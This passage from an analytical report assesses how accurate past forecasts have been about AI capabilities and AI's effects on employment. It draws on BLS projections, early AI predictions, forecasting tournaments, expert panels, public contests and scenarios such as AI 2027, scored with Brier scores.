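| Heavy-truck drivers | 1.80 million | +13% | +9% |
| Customer service representatives | 2.25 million | +18% | +32% |
| Interpreters and translators | 51,000 | +22% | +49% |
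| All jobs | 150.9 million | +10% | +7% |

(The fall in programmers looks worse than it was for the industry, because the bureau counts software developers separately.)

Lists of vulnerable jobs can be very misleading. Writers on automation had named interpreters and customer service representatives as vulnerable, yet both occupations grew far faster than average.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes its projections by estimating how much each industry will produce and how many workers it will need, then dividing those workers among occupations. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that for 2014–24 it correctly projected growth or decline 86% of the time. Predicting growth for all 22 major occupational groups would have been right almost as often, 82% of the time, because 18 of them grew.

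The bureau also compared its projections with a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. The bureau's projections were only slightly more accurate. They were closer for 475 of 820 detailed occupations, and their total error was about 7% smaller.

The bureau's projections have historically understated shifts in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three, according to *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025). For example, the bureau expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%.

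The BLS projections "are not designed to predict rapid changes" (Cleveland Fed, 2026). BLS is deliberately cautious and adjusts them for new technology only when it has convincing evidence, though it acknowledges that AI could make technology advance faster than it has in the past. The projections would therefore probably miss a sudden wave of AI job losses, so it is little reassurance about 2027 that they don't show one.

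The bureau's historical data are more useful as a base rate, because they cover hundreds of occupations instead of a few famous ones. Occupations that shrank by at least a quarter per decade between 1999 and 2018 had 9% of all jobs at the start, and those that shrank by at least half had only 1%. The steepest declines were mostly in small occupations. Amodei has warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, which would be far outside the range of these data. But no technology in those two decades could do most of what an office worker does.

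### What collections of old AI predictions show

Famous quotations give a distorted picture of what experts used to think. Muehlhauser traced many early AI predictions to their original sources and found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but was far from universal even then. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Another 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years.

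Some quotations are also unreliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and colleagues called other quotes in the article imaginary. Frey and Osborne nevertheless cite the prediction in their 2013 paper as an example of how hard technology is to predict.

Other early forecasters really were too optimistic, and they pushed their dates back. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, 24 years away.

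Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of AI's arrival in 2012. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those of earlier predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust a date that rests only on someone's authority. But collections of such predictions have their own bias. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

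The collections mostly concern when AI would match people, and few of their forecasts mention employment. The collections also can't settle whether current forecasts are wrong. Simon's prediction about machines and the Triple Revolution memorandum failed because the computers of the time couldn't do the work. Both would have failed whether AI displaces millions of office workers in 2030 or never displaces anyone, so early false alarms like these do little to show which will happen.

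Past failures are more useful for judging particular steps in an argument than for judging the whole argument. Earlier mistakes about what machines can do matter less now that METR and others measure it directly, but a prediction that infers job loss from a test score can still fail as Hinton's about radiologists did.

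## How accurate short-range AI forecasts have been since 2021

Since 2021, forecasters have made many short-range predictions about AI that are precise enough to check. Their record is a better guide to forecasts about 2027 than predictions from the 1960s are, because many of the same people are still forecasting with similar methods. They have often, but not always, underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Very few of the forecasts that have come due are about jobs.

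### How to score a probability forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose one person forecasts a 50% chance that US unemployment will reach 10% by the end of 2027, and another forecasts a 10% chance.

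| Forecast | Score if it doesn't happen | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If one person gives a 50% chance that unemployment will rise, another gives a much lower chance, and unemployment stays low, the second person gets a much better score. But an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time, so the first person may still have judged the evidence better.

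Many outcomes can show which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose these two people disagree in the same way about a series of events, each with a 50% chance of happening. The person who says 10% has an even chance of scoring better on any single event, but only about a 5% chance of being ahead after ten.

That calculation assumes the questions are independent, and questions about AI usually aren't. One unexpectedly good model can beat the forecasts on several tests at once, so ten forecasts that fail together may amount to little more than one mistake. There are also few resolved forecasts, a shortage that Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses.

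### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts gave to what AI later achieved.

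| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84 (lower is better). A forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge of AI, would have scored 0.25.

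The experts came closer on all four questions, but perhaps not because they understood AI better. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. Experts may tend to expect more progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

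Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Taken individually, neither group's members beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

This modestly supports extending trends such as METR's, at least over two or three years. But the formulas had an advantage, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such formulas would do badly in a year when a trend broke.

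The tournament can't yet show who is better at forecasting effects on work. It includes a question about labor force participation in rich countries, but the answer isn't due until 2030. Accuracy on the short-range questions also had no clear relationship with people's views about long-term risks, so a good record on test scores is little reason to trust someone's forecast for 2050.

### Early results from the expert panel

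The institute's standing panel, which gave the AGI dates of 2050 and 2047, has been making forecasts since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its first three surveys of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. One question concerned FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a PhD student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 94% in September 2026.

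A forecast about programming proved wrong even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved a combined three, which makes the jump look smaller. The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was also much too low.

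These results make the panel look more cautious than it is. A forecast that AI will score 75% by 2030 can turn out too low in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. The forecasts that resolve early are therefore mostly the ones where AI improved faster than expected. The olympiad question in the 2022 tournament has the same problem, because forecasters had to predict the year AI would win gold.

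One of the panel's resolved forecasts is more directly about work. Most members expected people to use AI for 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. The panel again underestimated AI use, but the survey had shown members an outdated starting figure of 2%, so their forecast implied that use would double in about a year. Murphy and colleagues later revised the starting figure to 4.1% for November 2024, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. If the figures are comparable, use grew by about 40%, more slowly than the panel expected.

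The median expert expected 18% by 2030. Rising from 5.7% to 18% by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 26% a year, so the forecast may yet prove too low.

### A solution that can't count before 2028

The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems chosen in 2000. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of about 20% by 2030. AI researchers had been far more pessimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, cited by Todd, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians could take several years to validate the solution.

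People who said that AI wouldn't solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 will probably get good scores, whether or not the solution from September 2026 holds up. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that at least two years must pass after publication before that can happen. The September 2026 solution therefore can't qualify before September 2028.

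Mayland noticed the rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. Todd gave 7% and now calls that "woefully off". If the question resolves as "no", Todd's forecast will still get an excellent Brier score of 0.005, because the score measures how well a forecaster predicted the answer to the question as written, which can differ from how well they understood AI.

### The public contests for 2025 and 2026

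AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited the public to forecast 2025, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were much more bullish than economists or most AI researchers. Epoch AI, which helped to analyze the results, gives these figures for the five tests in the contest:

| Test | Score when the contest opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
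|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. The organizers also let people give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five tests, an average of 81% of the ranges contained it, very close to the 80% they aimed for.

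People who already expected fast progress were fairly good at predicting test scores a year ahead. Some of them had an advantage because they made their forecasts after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% while the contest was still open. The median forecast for that test was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

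The contestants did worse on questions about revenue and public opinion. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their ranges contained that figure. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They overestimated public concern about technology, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected AI's effect on jobs to alarm people.

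They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median chances were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score is:

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

That is slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. A fourth question, about AI's ability to persuade, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

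AI Digest ran another contest for 2026, but nobody can score the whole of it until the year is over.

### How Kokotajlo's two scenarios did

*AI 2027* made many numerical predictions for 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo checked them in February 2026. They expressed each result as a pace, so if the world took six months to reach a figure that the scenario reached in two, the pace was one third. They then averaged the results within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and combined the categories. This gave 58–66%, depending on the kind of average, and led to their headline figure of about 65%.

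| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The top AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The SWE-bench prediction was a bad miss. The best score had been 72%, so AI made only 2.5 of the 13 points of progress in the scenario. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace. (The revenue figures for 2026 are from Todd, and the company is Anthropic.)

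Authors who grade their own forecasts have to make choices that affect the grade. If Lifland and Kokotajlo had averaged the individual predictions instead of the categories, the pace would have been 75% or 84% rather than 65%. They reasonably objected to that method because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. In the scenario, the most dramatic year starts 21 months after publication. It would instead start in December 2027 at 65% of the scenario's pace, or in May 2027 at 84%.

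The grade for time horizons depends even more on what they are compared with. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the team originally published. The team says that graph contained an error, though a strict grader might have used it anyway.

Their grade for AI's effect on research, which Second Thoughts considered the most important part, was low for a different reason. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, before the predictions began. AI's contribution then grew during the year, but from a lower starting point. The low grade therefore partly reflects the corrected starting estimate rather than a failed prediction.

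The verbal predictions are harder to grade because nobody had defined success in advance. The authors judged most of them to be on pace, with comments such as "This seems correct". They conceded some errors, including that the leading companies were closer together than the scenario had predicted.

Most of the figures come from public sources that anyone can check, and a grade of 65% is not high, but an outside assessment would be stronger evidence. Sarma and colleagues want independent organizations to test influential models of this kind and compare them with actual results. Todd's figure of 70–90% isn't independent, because he took it from an update that Lifland and colleagues published in August. By November, Lifland's team thought AI was speeding up research more than in the scenario.

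Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on an earlier essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he wrote alone in 2021 during a weekend workshop. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, divides the essay's predictions into technical ones, which mostly came true, and political and cultural ones, which mostly didn't. More than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves as they reasoned and then turn into agents, and that 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems. He has said that he was probably just wrong about AI changing people's political views.

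Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, in which China brings its AI companies together by mid-2026. In reality, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo's explanation is that people can predict capabilities by taking a trend line seriously, but no trend line shows how a government will respond. None of the predictions on Nardo's list is about employment, so the success of Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions is evidence only of his technical judgment.

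### Agents at work and AI-written code

In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this forecast as a miss.

The evidence on AI agents is mixed. Programmers did start using them for paid work. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. General-purpose agents did much worse. OpenAI released one in July 2025 that could book a trip, but Lifland and Kokotajlo write that such agents struggled to attract many users. In October, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

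Altman said only that the first agents might arrive, so he was roughly right if their arrival in one profession is enough. The second part of his claim was less accurate. Finance executives reported that AI had essentially no effect on employment at their firms in 2025, and there is little sign that agents had materially changed most companies' output by the end of the year.

In March 2025, Amodei made the bolder claim that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The Ledger counts this as a miss too, and for the world's code as a whole it almost certainly was. But nobody measures how much of the world's code AI writes, and AI writes a much larger share of the code at AI companies than elsewhere. By late 2026, it was writing most of the code at the leading ones.

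Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will probably take between six and 18. By that rule, Amodei's prediction should come true between September 2025 and September 2026, which fits the leading AI companies fairly well. The rule is based on 18 months of unusually fast progress, so it may not work for claims about the next few years.

Even a correct forecast about code would not have shown what would happen to jobs, because a programmer who no longer types code may spend the day deciding what to build and checking what AI has written.

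The Ledger's overall verdict is also less informative than it looks, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme. By September 2026, it had settled five of its 11 predictions and counted four as misses. The only success was the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. A site that picked the median forecasts of expert panels would have found mostly the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress.

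### Whether forecasts are too cautious about tests and too bold about work

Many people believe that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate skeptics predict.

The first half of this belief has reasonable support. The tournament, the panel, the 2025 contest and *AI 2027* provide 14 forecasts of test scores, time horizons or the olympiad. Nine were too cautious, two were about right and two were too bold. The result for the remaining one, the time-horizon forecast in *AI 2027*, depends on which curve is used. But four of the nine cautious forecasts could only have been proved wrong by now if AI progressed quickly. Excluding them leaves ten forecasts, of which five were too cautious. Both of the bold forecasts were about SWE-bench,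 so they are hardly independent of each other.

The second half has much less behind it:

| Forecast about work | Result |
|---|---|
| Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 | Partly right about programming, too bold about companies' output |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Too bold |
| New York-area service firms in 2024: 13% expected AI layoffs | Too bold; 1% reported any in 2025 |
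| The same survey in 2025: 13% expected AI layoffs | Too bold; 4% reported any in 2026 |
| Expert panel: AI assists 4% of work by the end of 2025 | Too low, though growth was slower than expected |
| Most forecasters: no large effect on employment or GDP by late 2026 | Right |

Four of the six forecasts were at least partly too bold. They came from executives predicting what their own companies or products would do. Only two of the four were about job losses, and both came from the same regional survey of businesses. Forecasters with no such stake, including Todd and most of the panel, expected the economy to carry on much as before, and so far they have been right.

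Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue, which is further evidence against the idea that people overestimate AI's usefulness. The 2025 contestants' revenue forecasts were too low, and so were those in *AI 2027* for both 2025 and 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Customers wouldn't spend that much if they didn't find AI useful, though they can spend it without cutting staff.

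So there is a case for moving a typical expert's forecast of AI capability somewhat earlier, but a weaker case for moving forecasts by people who already expect fast progress. Two results from one survey are far too few to calculate a correction for forecasts of job losses. Amodei's claim about code came true late, and AI has beaten many forecasts on tests, but neither fact is a good reason to dismiss or trust his warning about unemployment.

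One of the panel's forecasts about jobs can soon be checked. At 15 leading technology companies, the share of new hires with no more than a year's experience fell from 15% in 2023 to 7% by the time of the survey in late 2025. The median expert expected it to stay close to 7% in 2026 and for years afterward, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A further fall would suggest that experts had been too cautious about AI's effect on jobs as well, though some panel members think the wider economy affects this kind of hiring more than AI does.
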